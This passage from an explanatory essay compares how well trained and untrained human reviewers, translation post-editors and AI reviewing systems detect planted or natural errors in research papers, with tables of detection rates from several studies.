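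Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten trials in *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* It reports that reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors with training and 2.7 without. These figures come from one trial of 418 reviewers, probably the same trial discussed above, since they are close to its results for the third paper. Cochrane has little confidence in the figures. Even if they are right, trained reviewers still miss more than five of the nine errors on average.

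Training also affected the reviewers' verdicts. On the second paper, 92 percent of the self-taught group and 84 percent of those who attended the training day recommended rejection, compared with 76 percent of the untrained group. Rejection was the right verdict because the papers were so poor. Most untrained reviewers recommended it despite reporting an average of only two major errors, so a reviewer can reach the right verdict and still give the author little help in repairing the paper.

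### Readers who check a paper against itself

*Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) found that readers were very bad at noticing when a paper contradicts itself, which should be easier than judging its methods. The researchers asked 260 people in seven countries, from medical students to professors, to examine the tables and figures of a published heart study for discrepancies, meaning statements that can't all be true. The article had 39 discrepancies, none of them planted. In one, a table reported that 18.1 percent of 200 patients had a particular condition, which would be 36.2 people.

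The readers missed 95 percent of the discrepancies, and 62 percent of the readers found none. Eighty-two percent missed even the discrepancy that was noticed most often. The number of discrepancies a reader found correlated only weakly with the number of papers they had published (0.13) and slightly more strongly with the time they spent on the task (0.22).

Many of the readers had not really done what the researchers asked. Only 30 percent said they had looked for discrepancies in both of the article's first two tables. Others had compared the patient groups or looked for the conclusions, as people usually do with a trial report. Wallace and Hayes's freshmen had also defined their task wrongly, but they corrected sentences and neglected the whole, while these readers went straight to the main result and neglected the numbers it depended on.

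### Does polish hide faults?

Polished prose might make errors of content harder to notice. A garbled phrase makes a reader stop, but "The committee approved the plan" looks fine even if the committee rejected it. Researchers can study this effect in machine translation, where they can check the output against the original text. Machine translation also moved quickly from statistical systems, which assembled sentences from fragments of existing translations, often awkwardly, to neural systems, which usually produce fluent sentences.

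*The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) reused the design of a 2014 experiment in which college students corrected output from Google's statistical translation system. The new experiment used the same source text but gave students a neural translation. The amount of editing differed significantly, but the mental effort did not. This suggests that much of the effort goes into reading and judging a translation, which editors must do even when the draft is fluent.

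Yamada also found that students produced better final translations when they started from neural output. This does not show that they noticed a larger share of the errors, because the neural drafts may have had fewer errors to begin with. In the invented figures below, the neural draft leads to the better final text even though students miss a larger share of its errors.

| Draft | Errors in the draft | Errors corrected | Share corrected | Errors left |
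|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 20 | 14 | 70% | 6 |
| Neural | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5 |

Comparing the shares isn't quite enough either, because the errors that remain in a neural translation may be harder ones that students would also miss in clumsy prose. In *Post-editing neural machine translation versus phrase-based machine translation for English–Chinese* (Jia, Carl and Wang, 2019), nine raters scored the raw neural translations higher than the phrase-based ones for both fluency and accuracy. Since both improved together, it is hard to tell which of them affects an editor's work.

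A cleaner test would put the same mistranslation into two versions of a passage, one smooth and one clumsy, and give each version to different editors. If more editors missed it in the smooth version, the smooth prose would be the likely cause. But editors might instead miss it more often in the clumsy version, because repairing every line may leave them little attention for the meaning.

Polished prose may therefore hide faults, but these comparisons don't establish that it does. Neither does the finding that editors changed the scientific abstracts less when they found them readable. Cole and colleagues tested readers of widely differing expertise on an article with known errors, but people had written the article and all the errors were contradictions. None of these studies tests people of differing expertise on AI-written documents with known errors at each level, from spelling to argument.

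### One hundred errors in ten psychology papers

Researchers have also begun to plant errors in papers to test AI systems as reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) worked with the language model Claude to put ten errors into each of ten open-access psychology papers. The errors covered statistics, measurement, claims about cause and effect, and how far the results apply to other people. The AI systems found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important passages.

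The best system caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The table shows some of the results and the number of comments each system made on the ten papers. Refine.ink and Reviewer3 are commercial reviewing tools. The others are general language models, and newer versions have since replaced most of them.

| System | Errors caught | Comments made | Comments per error caught |
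|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning setting | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

Litvak did not check whether the comments that matched no planted error were false alarms. Many may be correct, since the original papers presumably had faults of their own. An author who used the best system would have to read about 51 comments per paper to find the seven that matched a planted error. Reaching the 93 would take even more reading, because the eleven systems in Litvak's ranking made 3,641 comments between them, or about 364 per paper, though many were probably duplicates.

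The 71 percent is not directly comparable with the *BMJ* reviewers' result, about 30 percent of the major errors, because the papers and errors were different. A busy reviewer who has found three serious flaws may also reasonably stop, while a language model can produce fifty comments for 30 cents. A fair comparison would require people and AI systems to review the same papers.

All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. Litvak had removed from one paper the information about preregistration (a public record of the research plan, made before the study) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a careful reviewer would ask whether the authors had tried many measures and reported only the ones that gave the results they wanted.

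A deletion is hard to detect because every remaining sentence can be correct. The reader has to know what such a paper should contain and notice that something is missing. In this respect, a deletion is more like a global problem than a misspelling is. Litvak also cites an earlier test, AbsenceBench, in which language models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when they had the original.

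Litvak checked only some of the errors by hand and used a language model to decide which comments matched the errors, so a gap of a few points between two systems means little. Because people wrote the ten papers, the results don't show how well AI systems would find faults in AI-written drafts, where a missing step or an invented reference might be more common than a changed number.

### Detection by type of error

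Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and also measured false alarms. There were four types of error, each with subtle, clear and blatant versions. The table shows the percentage of planted errors that some of the systems detected in the astrophysics papers. Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which looks up cited papers and runs calculations. Claude Code is an AI agent that can also run calculations.

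| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General issues | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47 | 80 | 74 | 82 | 71 |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 27 | 91 | 71 | 56 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 18 | 80 | 76 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 11 | 58 | 45 | 36 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence instruction | 4 | 13 | 2 | 27 | 12 |

With only about 45 errors of each type, most of these percentages could be off by 10 points or more. Still, except for Gemini with the short instruction, which caught few errors of either type, all five caught far fewer citation errors than errors in numbers. A reader can check a sum using the paper alone, but must know or look up someone else's result to notice that the paper misreports it. Skepthical always retrieves the cited papers, which probably explains its lead. It had no such lead on the machine-learning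 papers, perhaps because the language models could recall more of that literature without looking it up.

The last two rows resemble the result of Wallace and Hayes's eight-minute lesson. Detailed instructions about what to check tripled Gemini's detection rate but hardly improved GPT-5.5's, which was already 60 percent with the one-sentence instruction. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reports that adding one sentence about checking claims against results and figures raised detection from 12 to 22 percent in two older models. Without that sentence, neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising.

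The "general issues" column covers more than faults of argument. Its subtle errors include typos, its clear ones include methods that don't match the results, and its blatant ones include an abstract that contradicts the paper. A system could therefore raise its score in this column by finding more typos. "Subtle" and "blatant" also describe how far the planted text departs from the truth, not the level of the problem.

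Zubeldia and colleagues report false-alarm rates below 10 percent for most systems, and mathematics was the main source of false alarms. But they counted only clear-cut objections and excluded any that were open to interpretation, which would include most complaints about a weak argument. Some false alarms are easier to establish. For example, half of the reviews that Alharbi's models wrote from the text alone described figures the models had not received.

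### Why a contradiction is easier to score than a weak argument

Suppose a paper says 40 pupils took part in a reading club, but a table lists 52. The two numbers can't both be right, so any reviewer who points out the mismatch has found the error. Now suppose pupils who joined the club improved on a test, and the paper concludes that reading clubs raise test scores. One reviewer objects that keener pupils were more likely to join, another thinks the test was too easy, and a third accepts the argument because the authors call their result preliminary. All three may have a point, but a scorer who allows only one correct answer would have to mark at least two of them wrong.

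Cole and colleagues think weak methods are a far more common problem in research than plain discrepancies, but they limited their study to discrepancies because people can dispute whether an author has concluded too much from a weak study. The *BMJ* training trial shows how much room for dispute affects scoring. Agreement was 0.91, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when two researchers counted the planted errors in each review, and 0.65 when two editors rated each review's overall quality.

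Researchers can approximate faults of argument more closely by planting contradictions in important places. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) mapped how the claims and evidence in each of 257 AI papers supported one another, then used the maps to plant 1,164 contradictions at different distances from a main claim. AI reviewers caught more of those close to a main claim. This is encouraging, but authors usually repeat their main claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so a contradiction near one conflicts with more sentences and may be easier to catch.

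Planted contradictions can also be easier to find than natural ones because they disrupt the flow of the surrounding text. People who rated 50 of Teo and colleagues' contradictions judged that 34 percent did not flow coherently from one sentence to the next. When an AI system makes a mistake in its own draft, it usually writes the following sentences to fit the mistake, so there may be no awkward transition for a reader to notice.

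Another method is to strengthen a claim beyond the evidence. Alharbi gives the example of changing "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods". Overclaiming is a fault of argument, but a scorer can mark it objectively here only because the paper's own results contradict the new claim. The argument about reading clubs has no such contradiction, since its numbers can all agree and its conclusion can match its abstract even though the evidence doesn't support the conclusion.

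A test of whether reviewers catch weak arguments would probably need several experts to first read each paper and agree on its main weaknesses. The experts would also need to judge objections missing from their list, since a reviewer might be right about something they had all overlooked. Even a list of plain discrepancies can be incomplete. Cole and colleagues knew of 37 before their study began, and their readers found two more.
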